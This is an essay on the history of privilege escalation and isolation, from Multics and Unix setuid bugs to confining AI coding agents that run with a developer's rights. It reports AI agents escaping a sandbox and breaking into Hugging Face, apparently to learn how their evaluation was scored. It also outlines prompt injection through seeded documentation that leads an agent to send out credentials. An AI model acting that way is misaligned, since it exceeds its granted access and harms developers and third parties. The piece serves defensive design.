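# What decades of privilege escalation teach about confining AI agents on workstations

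## What a program on a shared computer is allowed to do

Privilege escalation happens when a program, or the person running it, gains rights that a computer system's rules did not grant. It has been a problem since the 1960s, when people began using the same machine at the same time and the operating system had to keep them out of each other's work. Designers have since developed many isolation schemes, from file permissions to virtual machines. These schemes matter again because programmers now let AI systems run commands on their own computers, and such a system usually starts with every right the programmer has.

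### Kernels, processes and user IDs

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware directly. Every other program has to go through it to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. A process is a running program, including its code, memory, open files and the records the kernel keeps about it. One of those records is the user ID, a number that identifies the account the process runs for.

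Most of today's permission rules go back to Unix, which began at Bell Labs around 1969 and whose model both Linux and macOS follow. Ritchie and Thompson, in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, describe the scheme as quite simple, and it is. Each user has a number. Each new file carries the number of its owner, along with nine protection bits that allow or deny reading, writing and executing, separately for the owner, for the owner's group and for everybody else. (A tenth bit marks setuid programs, which run with the rights of the file's owner instead of those of the person who starts them.)

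When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the process's user ID with the owner's to choose which permission bits apply, as described in the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*. If the IDs match, the kernel uses the owner's three bits. If they differ but the process belongs to the file's group, it uses the group's bits. Otherwise it uses the last three, which cover everyone else. The check doesn't depend on which program is running, who wrote it or what the user wanted from it.

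One account, root (user ID 0), passes the file checks whatever the permission bits are. Ritchie and Thompson exempted it because the protection would otherwise constantly block programs that back up and restore the whole file system. Linux has since divided root's power into several dozen pieces, confusingly called capabilities, but a process running as root ordinarily holds them all.

### What a new process inherits

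A Unix process starts when an existing process copies itself. The copy then usually replaces its code with another program's. When a user logs in with the right password, the login program sets its own user ID to that user's and then replaces itself with the shell, the program that reads typed commands. Each command then runs in a copy of the shell. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a copy inherits its parent's user and group IDs. The user ID set at login therefore passes to the editor, the compiler and any programs they start.

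A program inherits other things from the program that started it. *Privileged Programs*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, lists open files, resource limits, Linux capabilities and environment variables, which are named text values. The lecturer calls inheritance "the source of a lot of danger". Programmers often keep passwords and access tokens in a shell's environment variables so that their tools can find them, and every program they start from that shell gets a copy, whether or not it needs one.

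Ritchie and Thompson were programmers and wanted a system on which it was easy to write, test and run programs. Letting a program inherit its user's permissions makes this easier. A text editor, for example, can open any of its user's files without the user first listing them. The arrangement works well as long as the program does what its user wants.

### Privilege escalation and ambient authority

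Privilege escalation can go upwards or sideways. An ordinary user's process may gain root's powers, and with them control of the whole machine, or it may gain access to another ordinary user's files and programs without involving root. Microsoft's term "elevation of privilege" includes obtaining "more privilege than authorized", which fits both cases. In both, the program gains access that the rules don't allow, so a program that does serious harm using only the access it was given has not escalated its privileges.

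And those rights are broad. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their picture is a world with doors but no keys, where a door simply opens when the right person walks up to it. Unix file permissions are their example. A process names a file and the request succeeds or fails; at no point does the process present a credential for that file in particular. (A program with rights of its own can be led to use them for somebody who lacks them, and the name for such a program is a confused deputy.)

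Miller and colleagues also explain why the rules apply to accounts rather than to individual programs. Whoever maintains a file's access list has to know the names on it, which is practical for people because they come and go slowly, but not for processes, which start and end all day. Plain file permissions therefore make it hard to follow the principle of least privilege, that each program should hold only the rights its task needs, because users have no ready way to start a program with only some of their own rights.

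### A coding agent on a developer's laptop

A coding agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to carry out software tasks. It reads and edits files, runs the tests, checks the results and tries again. Two widely used agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Prasakis (2026) points out in *SideKernel* that developers run these agents directly in the terminal of their own machine. The kernel treats the agent like any other process started by the shell. The agent and every command it runs have the developer's user ID and a copy of the developer's environment variables.

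Some developers put the agent in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network and system functions it can reach. Of the 68 coding agent users Prasakis surveyed, 26 were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never tried one. Prasakis recruited them through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and a Georgia Tech course, and treats the result as anecdotal. Since a third of the sample worked in security, the survey could easily overstate how common sandboxes are among developers in general.

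Suppose a developer who is the only user of a laptop starts an agent in a project folder, without a sandbox, and asks it to fix a failing test. The job needs that folder and a few programming tools. The process can reach a good deal more:

| On the laptop | What access to it gives | Obstacles other than file permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, in this project and all the others | Unpublished work, to copy, alter or delete | On a Mac, a consent prompt for certain folders |
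| SSH keys, the files that log the developer in to other computers | Entry to servers and code-hosting accounts | A passphrase, if the developer set one |
| Browser data, such as cookies and saved passwords | Websites where the developer is signed in | Encryption, of varying strength |
| Cloud tokens, in configuration files and environment variables | Rented servers, databases and the bill for them | Often none |
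| Shell start-up files, which run whenever a terminal opens | A hold on every later session | Usually none |

File permissions do not protect the developer's own files from the agent, because the agent runs under the developer's user ID and has the same access. A careful developer will have made the SSH key readable only by its owner, but that only blocks other accounts, and the laptop has no other users. Making a file read-only helps prevent accidental changes, but a process with the owner's user ID can make it writable again. Permissions do protect the operating system, because its files belong to root, but the developer could reinstall those in an afternoon.

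Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that neither Chrome nor any other application can defend against someone who can run software under the user's account. Such an attacker can alter programs, change settings and environment variables, and read any data the account owns.

An agent may also run a stranger's code with the developer's rights. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are add-on packages of written instructions and scripts that people download for their agents. Many agent frameworks run these scripts directly in the user's local environment, where they can read environment variables and the files that hold cloud credentials. Nobody has to approve access to each credential, and the community registries that distribute skills don't systematically check how those skills handle credentials.

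Most of the obstacles in the last column come from newer systems that check the program as well as the account. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* states that in macOS 10.15 and later, an app needs the user's consent before it can read files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive or on network volumes. These rules are separate from file permissions, and The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) notes that they also cover command-line tools.

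A coding agent that runs as a command-line tool has no window in which to ask for consent. According to the Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025), macOS instead traces the tool back to its parent app, which is Terminal for anything typed there. Many people therefore give Terminal access to the full disk, and an agent that they start there has it too. SSH keys and cloud credentials usually sit in hidden folders in the home directory that are not among the places Apple names.

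On Windows, Chrome long relied on an encryption service that protects cookies from the computer's other users but not from code running as the logged-in user, which is how most malware runs. In Chrome 127, Google (2024) tied the encrypted cookies to Chrome's own identity, and a service with system privileges now checks which application is requesting decryption. To steal the cookies, an attacker has to gain system privileges or inject code into Chrome, both of which are harder and more likely to set off antivirus software. Google claims only to make theft harder, which is probably accurate.

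### Mistakes, injected instructions and aims of the agent's own

All this access matters because the agent may not do what the developer wants. The simplest reason is a mistake. Even without an attacker, the model could misunderstand the task or confuse one folder with another, and delete a month of work.

There may be an attacker, though. In prompt injection, an agent reads text in some material and treats it as instructions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent reads project documentation that somebody has seeded with instructions, and follows them as part of its normal analysis. The commands it runs inherit the credentials in its environment, and outgoing network requests carry those credentials away. Nobody exploits a vulnerability at any step. There is also no privilege escalation in the terms set out above, because the agent had the right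 to do each of these things.

The agent may also pursue an aim nobody gave it. Prasakis cites OpenAI agents that got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

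A boundary has to hold in all of these cases. Prasakis regards the reason an agent turns hostile as "immaterial" and designs for an agent that already has full control of everything inside the sandbox. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) likewise groups mistakes and prompt injection with malicious dependencies (outside code that a project downloads and runs) as things that can redirect an agent's authority. A weak boundary is still worth having because it will stop an agent that crosses it by mistake, and mistakes may well be the most common problem. However, the developer cannot know in advance that mistakes are all the boundary will have to stop.

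Trying to detect bad instructions or intentions does not solve this problem. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) accepts that better detection reduces the risk but argues that it cannot remove it, so explicit constraints should determine what an agent is allowed to do, whatever someone has persuaded the model to attempt. File permissions are one such constraint, since they apply regardless of motive, but on the laptop they set the same limits for everything run under the account.

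### When a protection has held up

A protection has held up if its maker treats a breach as a security bug, if it has survived years of exposure to people with reason to break it, and if its failures were coding errors that a patch could fix. Few protections meet all three criteria, and a protection can meet some but fail others.

The protection that software makers promise varies widely, even among one maker's products. Microsoft publishes criteria for which flaws in Windows get a security update. It defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data "with different levels of trust", and lists ten boundaries for which it intends to fix sufficiently severe flaws. They include the boundaries between one user and another, between an ordinary process and the kernel, and between virtual machines. User Account Control, the prompt that appears before a program makes system-wide changes,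 is not one of the ten. Microsoft classes it as defence in depth, meaning that it helps but has limits by design, and by default does not issue security updates for ways around it. Microsoft also states that Windows Server Containers, which share the host's kernel, are not a security boundary against hostile tenants.

Customers could easily mistake all of these for security boundaries, so it is useful that Microsoft publishes which ones are. But Microsoft is classifying its own product, and a company can keep its count of vulnerabilities low by ruling a whole kind of attack out of scope. Sometimes it has good reasons, as Chrome's developers do when they exclude attacks by software that runs under the user's account. An agent that runs under a developer's account and reads that developer's SSH key does not breach the user boundary either, and no vendor would issue a patch for it.

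Exposure to attack tests a maker's security claims. The test is stronger when a design has been in wide use for longer, attackers had more to gain by breaking it, and their findings are public. The Unix permission scheme has been tested this way for more than fifty years. The lack of known escapes from a sandbox released last spring is still weak evidence that it is secure, and a twenty-year-old design with a list of repaired bugs may well be the safer choice.

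The kind of failure matters as much as the number. A patch can correct code that departs from what its designers intended, but a flawed design causes harm even when the program does exactly what they intended. For example, Windows encryption was working as designed when it left Chrome's cookies open to any program of the same user, so Google had to add a different mechanism instead of patching an error. The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart at first, because a design that asks too much of programmers also produces errors in code, each of which looks isolated and has its own patch. People start to suspect the design only after a run of similar errors, often over many years and in programs by different people.

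## Time-sharing and Multics: the first attempts to separate users, 1960s to 1975

Time-sharing lets several people use one computer at once. The processor runs each person's program for a fraction of a second before moving to the next, so everyone seems to have a machine to themselves. MIT designed one of the first such systems, the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), in 1961. Because users shared the machine, a faulty program could damage another user's work, and a nosy user could read it. Van Vleck, in *B2 Security Evaluation*, gives a more mundane motive for many of CTSS's protections: MIT had to keep the operating system running and its records of each person's computer time accurate.

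Keeping users completely apart is fairly easy. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a scheme built around one special processor register. The register holds the start and length of the memory that the current program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against it. Only the supervisor, roughly today's kernel, may change the register. A processor bit records whether the supervisor is running, and a user's program can set that bit only with an instruction that also transfers control to the supervisor at a planned entry point.

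But users didn't want complete separation. CTSS revealed "a huge appetite to share programs and data", as Saltzer recalls in Van Vleck's history. To allow sharing, a system has to permit some access between users and decide who gets each kind. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline, where a reservation agent may book seats for passengers whose names he can supply but may not print the flight's full passenger list. In 1975 many of the most widely used commercial systems still couldn't stop a determined user from reading everything on the machine.

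### What Multics offered

MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began Multics in the mid-1960s as a "computer utility", a large machine that would serve many customers with conflicting interests. Honeywell later took over General Electric's part and sold the system. Multics kept programs and data in segments, and each segment had an access control list naming who could read, write or execute it. An owner could give access to two particular colleagues, which Unix's nine permission bits can't express unless an administrator sets up a group. The supervisor checked the list when a process first requested the segment and recorded the permitted access in a descriptor, which the hardware checked at every later reference.

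Multics also sorted code into eight concentric rings. The core of the supervisor ran in ring 0, with the most power, and ordinary users' programs ran in ring 4. A program in an outer ring could call code in an inner one only through designated entry points, called gates. A process's rights therefore depended on its current ring as well as on its user. (Unix has no such rings and uses setuid programs for some of the same purposes.)

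A program that calls the supervisor through a gate often passes it an address, such as where to write the result. The supervisor runs in ring 0 and can write to memory that the caller can't, so if it doesn't check the address, it could overwrite protected data on the caller's behalf. This is known as the confused deputy problem. The first Multics machine, the 645, had no hardware for rings, so software had to make these checks. Its successor in 1973, the 6180, checked in hardware whether the caller was allowed to use the address.

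The hardware could confirm that the caller was allowed to use the memory holding its arguments, but the arguments could still change between the supervisor's check and its use of them. MIT researchers who audited the supervisor in 1973 and 1974 found at least eight exploitable errors of this kind, according to Van Vleck. The fix was to copy the arguments into the inner ring before using them. Evaluators who reviewed the code a decade later found more errors.

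### The Air Force evaluation

A 1965 paper on the supervisor stated that Multics "does not safeguard against sustained and intelligently conceived espionage". But the US Air Force wanted a machine in the Pentagon that people with Secret and Top Secret clearances could use at the same time. In *Thirty Years Later*, published in 2002 with a reprint of their 1974 report, Karger and Schell recall that the Air Force offered Honeywell a project to improve Multics's security. Honeywell at first declined because it considered the system secure enough, and Karger and Schell, who were Air Force officers, then set out to show that it wasn't.

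They had less than half of one person's time and aimed to find one weakness each in the hardware, software and operating procedures. They tested attacks on an Air Force Multics machine at Rome, New York, before using them on MIT's, and tried to avoid notice as real spies would. Like any user at MIT, they could read the source code, but they used no privileged accounts on the machines they attacked. They did no real harm, and they waited to publish until Honeywell had repaired the flaws they described.

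To test the hardware, they ran a program that checked the protection circuits once a minute for 1,100 hours, and no component failed. While experimenting with the program, though, they noticed that the processor skipped the access check for one rare arrangement of instructions. Engineers had introduced the mistake in a modification at MIT and copied it to every other site.

They found three flaws in the software. The code that checked arguments did not handle one kind of pointer. Developers had also moved a privileged error handler out of ring 0 to make it faster, and users could now call it with values its developers had never expected. The third flaw arose when developers unlocked a register that supervisor code relied on, without finishing their search for code that depended on the lock. The last two flaws came from reasonable changes, made for speed and convenience, that broke an assumption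 elsewhere in the system.

Once Karger and Schell could alter the supervisor's data, they could also defeat the procedural controls. They could change the identity the supervisor held for them to pass as any user, and correct the file dates that should have revealed tampering. They called controls such as passwords and auditing "security blankets" as long as the underlying hardware and software didn't work. They estimated that the attacks took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, and that two of the software flaws took about half an hour each to identify.

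They considered trap doors, hidden changes that let their author past the protections, considerably more important than any of these bugs. They planted a harmless one in the Multics software at MIT, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. They hinted at it in their 1974 report, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during an audit at General Motors. They also pointed out that a compiler could insert a trap door into the programs it built, including new versions of itself. Ken Thompson later built such a compiler for an early version of Unix and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

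An attacker who relies on a bug has to find another once the vendor repairs it, but a trap door stays in place through such repairs. Testing is unlikely to reveal a trap door that responds only to a key its author knows. One successful case showed that a manufacturer could unknowingly distribute an attacker's code to its customers, though not how often this happens.

Karger and Schell concluded in 1974 that Multics was better than its competitors but suitable only where all users were trustworthy to some degree. In 2002 they judged that the systems then on sale were weaker than Multics and used in more dangerous environments. By then, buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, were among the most common routes of attack, but Multics had had almost none. Its main programming language, PL/I, required programmers to declare a maximum length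 for every string, and its hardware prevented data from being executed as code. Karger and Schell cited two high-security kernels as evidence that vendors could do better, but they weren't neutral judges, since Karger had worked on one and Schell on the other.

### The reference monitor

The theory behind the evaluation came from a panel that reported to the Air Force in 1972. The panel used the term reference monitor for the hardware and software that check every attempt by a program to reach data. The monitor must be tamper-proof, must be invoked for every reference, and must be small enough to prove correct. Karger and Schell wrote that other systems of the day tried and failed to meet the first condition, usually left bypasses that broke the second, and were far too large for the third.

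Multics had hardware that suited the first two conditions, but its supervisor was too big. Ring 0 had about 44,000 lines of code in 1974, and trusted processes outside it had about 10,000 more. All of this belonged to what people later called the trusted computing base, the code that must work correctly for a protection to hold. Some of it, such as the part that linked programs together, was in ring 0 only for efficiency. A project to remove such code produced prototypes that looked likely to halve the kernel but slow the system noticeably. According to Van Vleck, nobody had the resources to finish the project, and none of its work reached the product.

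### Lampson's confinement problem

A reference monitor can decide whether a program may read a file, but it doesn't settle what the program then does with the contents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on private data. The service can reach only what the customer gives it, yet it may still pass that data to its owner. A service that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves nothing for the customer to notice. (A developer who lets a coding agent read a private project is in much the same position.)

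Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three groups:

- Storage channels are places the service can write to and someone else can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill, which could have information encoded in the amount.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all. A service can vary how hard it works the machine, for instance, and another program can observe the change in speed.

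Forbidding the service to call any other program would stop the leaks, but even an ordinary request to the supervisor is such a call, so hardly any useful program could run. Lampson suggests instead that the customer specify the bill and the load on the machine, and that the supervisor enforce them, if necessary by slowing the program down. He accepts that this may be inefficient. A less demanding alternative is to tolerate some leakage and limit its rate.

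According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little penalty, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably. Multics's developers settled for limiting covert channels. In the 1980s, one developer wrote a test program that moved data from Top Secret to Unclassified at up to 110 baud, roughly ten characters a second. Another wrote software that slowed Multics down when it detected someone using a known channel.

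### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Saltzer had listed five design principles in a 1974 article on Multics, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012). A year later he and Schroeder had eight:

| Principle | What it asks of designers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep protection small and simple | Reviewers can read a short supervisor line by line |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule allows it | A file that nobody has thought about stays private |
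| Complete mediation | Check every access | An owner withdraws a right, and the next attempt to use it fails |
| Open design | Don't rely on a secret design | Anyone may know how the login check works, but not the password |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where feasible | A bank's safe-deposit box needs two keys |
| Least privilege | Give each program and user only the rights the job needs | The military limits secrets to people with a "need to know" |
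| Least common mechanism | Minimise what all users share and depend on | A new function goes into a library that users can replace, not the supervisor |
| Psychological acceptability | Make correct use easy | Permission settings match the way people think about sharing |

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, because "no one knows how to build a system without flaws". In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) finds that least privilege and separation of privilege became staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". Those last two are very close to the requirements that a reference monitor be small and always invoked.

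### Why "penetrate and patch" lost favour

Other researchers collected flaws to see what they had in common. At Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, the Research in Secured Operating Systems project (RISOS) studied IBM's OS/MVT, the UNIVAC 1100 Series system and TENEX. In the project's final report, Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976), in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, sort the flaws into seven categories:

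- **Incomplete parameter validation:** the system doesn't fully check the values a program passes to it.
- **Inconsistent parameter validation:** different parts of the system apply different rules to the same value.
- **Implicit sharing of privileged or confidential data:** one user's data remains in memory that another user receives.
- **Asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization:** something changes between the check and the use.
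- **Inadequate identification, authorization or authentication:** the system fails to establish who is asking or what they may do.
- **Violable prohibition or limit:** the manual forbids something that the system doesn't prevent.
- **Exploitable logic error:** the program's reasoning is wrong in some other way that an attacker can use.

According to the report's foreword, the same flaw tended to "reappear repeatedly in different systems". A parallel project at the University of Southern California recorded more than 100 errors from six systems, including Multics and Unix. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) reports that the project's researchers hoped to automate the search for flaws but found their method hard to automate. Research then turned towards building systems without such errors.

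The usual practice had been to "penetrate and patch", which meant looking for flaws, repairing them and looking again. Landwehr and colleagues write that this work rarely ended, because some repairs introduced new flaws and some flaws had to stay because the system depended on them. A team's failure to break in was also little evidence that a system was secure, since an attacker needed only one serious flaw that the team had missed.

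In 1984, after ten years of repairs and new hardware, a US government team tested Multics again and confirmed 70 flaws. Most were not exploitable, but five allowed an attacker to take over the system. Olin Sibert, one of the evaluators, had been highly confident that they would find nothing serious, but he wrote a working attack on the evening after their first day of discussion. Most of the 70 flaws were simple programming mistakes, and none was a design error.

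The alternative was to build a small kernel and prove it correct, but few customers would pay for that. Mainstream systems still rely on patches, so most people depend on a method that researchers rejected in the 1970s.

### How much Multics's record proves

Critics of Multics's reputation for security argue that too few people had the chance to attack it. Honeywell sold it to only about 80 sites. Van Vleck acknowledges that its designers assumed a closed machine room with trained and trusted operators, and the 1980s evaluation left out its internet software. Landwehr and colleagues similarly warn that if a system is missing from their collection of flaws, usually people had just tested it less thoroughly or documented its flaws less openly.

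The critics are right that a short list of break-ins at 80 sites is weak evidence of how Multics would have fared on today's internet. The lack of buffer overflows is better evidence because it came from the language and hardware, which would have worked the same way on a million machines.

The rings are harder to defend. Shapiro (2004), in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, argues that later systems achieved comparable security by running many small processes protected from one another, using ordinary paged memory and a simple division between user and supervisor. In his account, Multics failed for economic reasons. By 1973 it solved the problems of 1964 very well, but it depended on expensive, proprietary hardware just as customers were moving to small machines of their own. Unix, which Bell Labs programmers started after the company left the Multics project, benefited from that cheaper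 hardware. It adopted many of Multics's ideas but, in Shapiro's judgement, neither preserved nor successfully replaced the main ones that had made Multics secure.

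## Setuid programs and why they kept failing, 1973 to 2002

Early Unix kept every account's entry in a single password file. The SUID chapter of *Practical UNIX & Internet Security* points out that users needed to change their own passwords, but permission to write to the file would have let them change everyone else's too. The nine permission bits apply to a whole file, so they can't give a user access to just one line. A Multics access list couldn't do this either, because it specified who could write to a segment but not what they could write there.

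Dennis Ritchie's answer was to put a program between the user and the file. The file's owner supplies a program that makes only the permitted changes. The owner also sets the program's setuid bit, so that it runs with the owner's rights no matter who starts it. According to McIlroy's *A Research UNIX Reader*, Unix had this mechanism by the first edition of its manual, in 1971. Bell Labs applied for a patent on it in 1973.

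Ritchie's patent, *Protection of Data File Contents*, uses the example of a file that records how much computer time each user has consumed. Each user should be able to see only their own record. The kernel can't enforce this because its permissions apply to whole files. The file's owner therefore writes a setuid program that looks up who is running it and returns only that person's record. The program can apply any test its designer thinks of, but the file's privacy now depends on the designer having thought of the right tests, so the program has become part of the trusted computing base.

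Programmers found many uses for setuid. *On the Security of UNIX* (Ritchie, 1977) describes a game that records its players' scores in a file they can't edit. The program that lists a machine's processes was also setuid, because it had to read protected memory, which only root could do. The program that changes passwords also ran as root, because root owned the password file. It needed to change only one line of that file, but running as root let it read or alter every file on the machine.

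### Real, effective and saved user IDs

A setuid program runs on behalf of one user with another user's privileges, so the kernel has to record both users. *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) explains that each process has three user IDs. The real ID identifies the user who started the process. The kernel uses the effective ID for most permission checks. The saved ID stores an earlier ID so the process can switch back to it.

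Suppose that user 1000 starts a setuid program that belongs to root, whose ID is 0:

| Stage | Real | Effective | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's shell, beforehand | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| The program starts | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| It drops root temporarily | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| It regains root | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| It drops root permanently | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner explain in *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity* (2008) that a temporary drop limits the damage from programming mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file. It doesn't stop an attacker who has taken control of the process, because the attacker's code can regain root. Only a permanent drop prevents this. The two states differ in only one of the process's user IDs, and a programmer testing whether the process can still open root's files would see no difference, because those checks use the effective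 ID.

The first Unix systems had no saved ID, so a process that gave up root could not get it back. AT&T's System V and Berkeley's BSD fixed this separately. System V added the saved ID, while BSD let a process swap its real and effective IDs. Later systems borrowed from both, so ID-changing calls with the same name ended up having different effects on different systems.

### Early reports of trouble

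In 1977, Ritchie wrote that Unix had not been developed "with security, in any realistic sense, in mind". He called the mere notion of an all-powerful user a "blemish" on any protection scheme, and warned about setuid programs that were "not sufficiently careful of what is fed into them".

His example was an earlier version of the mail program. It ran as root so that it could deliver messages into directories that their owners had closed to others. But it also used root's rights on any file the sender named, without checking whether the sender was allowed to access it. Users could therefore read other people's private files and even become root.

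Between 1981 and 1983, computer scientist Matt Bishop wrote a report on Unix vulnerabilities but never published it. In *Reflections on UNIX Vulnerabilities*, a later history that begins with this report, he writes that Unix was developed in a "friendly, collaborative environment" and that its vulnerabilities began to matter as it moved into less friendly ones.

In 1984 Jim Reeds of Bell Labs wrote a memorandum about setuid programs that start a shell. For example, a programmer who wants to print a file may find it easiest to have the shell run the printing program. Variables inherited from the user then help determine which program the shell runs, and that program runs with root's rights. Some library routines start a shell without the programmer realising it.

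The memorandum was hard to find until a scan went online in January 2025. Coopersmith (2025) quotes its conclusion in */bin/sh*, a post to a security mailing list. Reeds advised that no setuid program should start a shell, except the one whose purpose is to switch users, and that programs should give up their extra rights before running anything else if possible. He added that "the typical UNIX system has too many setuid programs". Ramey (2025), who maintains the Bash shell, commented that, apart from the shell's handling of one inherited variable, the weaknesses were "sloppy, but common, programming practices in setuid programs".

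### Bishop's rules

If the problem was sloppy practice, better instructions should help. Bishop's *How To Write a Setuid Program* (1987) gave eleven rules, each with the failure it was meant to prevent.

Bishop's first recommendation was to run the program as the least dangerous account possible. At one site the games ran as root, and some of them let players open a shell without leaving the game. That shell also ran as root. The site fixed this the day somebody discovered it. Bishop recommended that games belong to an account that owns nothing else. Programs should also reset their IDs and close sensitive files before starting another program, because the new program would otherwise inherit both.

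Other rules dealt with programmers' assumptions. One Unix utility let users schedule commands for later, and a background process ran each scheduled file with the rights of the file's owner. Its programmers had assumed that the owner had submitted the file. That was false whenever somebody had left a file in the right directory that anyone could write to. Bishop fixed this by recording each submission in a protected log and checking the log before running anything.

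Root's exemption from permission checks could also break a program's safeguards. Programmers sometimes used a file with no write permission as a lock, so that a second program's attempt to create the same file would fail, signaling it to wait. If the second program ran as root, it would overwrite the file and continue.

Perhaps the most useful of Bishop's rules is that a setuid program should stop at any condition its writer wasn't sure how to handle. Programmers usually try to make software recover from errors instead. When early versions of the program for switching users couldn't open the password file, they gave the user root's rights, on the assumption that the system was badly broken and the user would need to repair it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would have ruled this out.

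Like Bishop, Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto compiled advice on writing setuid programs. Christiansen (1991) reposted a February 1987 version of his checklist, *SETUID(7)*, which has more than thirty items. Spencer warned that the user might start the program with its standard output closed, with no memory or processes to spare, or in a directory that the program can't read. A signal might also interrupt it at a bad moment, and another might arrive while it was handling the first. He noted that the list "really is rather long" and "probably incomplete".

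### Check-then-use races

One recommendation on Spencer's list was itself risky. A setuid program was supposed to check the user's permissions with a particular kernel call before reading or writing a file for that user. The call correctly uses the real user ID, but its result may be out of date by the time the program acts on it.

A file name in Unix is an entry in a directory, and anybody who can write to the directory can make the name refer to a different file. Suppose a setuid program running as root saves its output wherever the user asks. It first checks that the user may write to the named file, and then it opens that name. If someone makes the name refer to another file between those two steps, the program opens and writes to a file it never checked. The kernel allows this because the program's effective ID is root.

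Bishop (1997), in *Writing Safe Privileged Programs*, calls the underlying mistake assumed atomicity, which means treating two operations as one that nothing can interrupt. Auditors had found the same mistake in the Multics supervisor, where a caller could change its arguments after the supervisor had checked them. Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch it, because nothing goes wrong unless another process acts in the gap between the two operations. The gap may last a tiny fraction of a second, but an attacker who fails can try again.

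Temporary files have a similar weakness. If a program closes one and reopens it later, someone may have replaced it in the meantime, and if the replacement has the same owner and group, the program can hardly tell. If a program creates a file with loose permissions and tightens them a moment later, the file is also exposed in between.

The fix is to combine the check and the use. If the program takes on the user's ID before opening the file, the kernel checks the user's permissions as it opens the file. Bishop's 1987 paper describes a more elaborate version for creating a user's file. The program starts a second process, which takes on the user's IDs and creates the file, while the first process passes it the data. Both versions work only if a process can reliably give up its rights.

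### "Setuid Demystified"

Chen and colleagues found that even this was difficult. The most common call for changing IDs is also named setuid. On Linux and Solaris, it set all three IDs if the effective ID was root, and only the effective ID otherwise. On FreeBSD, it set all three in both cases. The POSIX standard was supposed to make Unix systems compatible, but it allowed this difference. Under POSIX, the result depended on whether a process had "appropriate privileges", which each system could define as it liked.

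A program may start as root, drop root temporarily, and later call setuid to drop it permanently. This works on FreeBSD. On Linux and Solaris, setuid leaves the saved ID at 0 because the effective ID is no longer root, so the process can still regain root. The call reports success on all three systems, so a programmer who checks the result, as the textbooks recommend, would not detect the failure.

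The researchers first read the kernels' source code, but this was slow and they made mistakes. They then built a finite state automaton, a formal model that lists the possible states and the calls that lead from one to another. Each state was a triple of real, effective and saved IDs. Since an ID is a 32-bit number, there are (2³²)³ = 2⁹⁶ such triples, too many to examine.

They got round this by noticing that the kernel treats all ordinary users alike. If every non-root ID in a state and a call is consistently replaced with another, the outcome is the same apart from that replacement. A process with IDs (100, 100, 100) therefore behaves like one with (200, 200, 200). For a program that deals only with root and one other user, each of the three IDs is either root or that user, which gives 2³ = 8 states. Even the general case is small, because a state contains at most three ordinary IDs and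 a call can include at most three more.

A test program filled in the model by putting a new process into each state, making each possible call and recording the resulting IDs. This took a few seconds. The researchers still had to read the kernel code, but only to confirm that it did nothing with user IDs except compare two of them, compare one with zero, copy one or set one to zero. On Linux, each state needed an extra bit because the result also depended on one of the system's capabilities.

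The researchers used the model to find errors in the manual pages of Red Hat Linux and FreeBSD, and a bug in the Linux kernel. Linux has a fourth user ID, which it uses for file access, and under some conditions this ID could still be root after the other three had changed. They also used the model to correct their own earlier description of the calls, which they had worked out by hand.

### Sendmail's two failed drops

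Chen and colleagues describe a case from Sendmail, a widely used mail program. Version 8.10.1 ran as root so that ordinary users could add messages to the mail queue, and it was meant to drop root permanently before doing anything risky on a user's behalf. The call it used to drop root depended on a capability, one of the pieces into which Linux had divided root's power so that programs could run with less of it. A kernel bug let a user start Sendmail without that capability. The call then changed only the effective user ID and reported success, so an attacker could regain full root privileges. Linux's developers fixed the kernel in version 2.2.16.

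Sendmail's developers then reduced the program's privileges, as Bishop would have advised. From version 8.12.0 it stopped running as root and ran instead with the rights of a special group that could write to the mail queue and do little else. The developers used the equivalent call for groups to drop those rights. But that call, too, changes all three IDs only for a process whose effective user ID is root. Sendmail's no longer was, so the saved group ID kept its old value and the program did not fully give up the group's rights.

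Neither flaw was enough to break into a machine, because an attacker first had to take over Sendmail through some other bug, such as a buffer overflow. Both flaws were therefore failures of a second line of defence. The second flaw exposed only the mail queue's group, not root, so the move away from root was still worthwhile.

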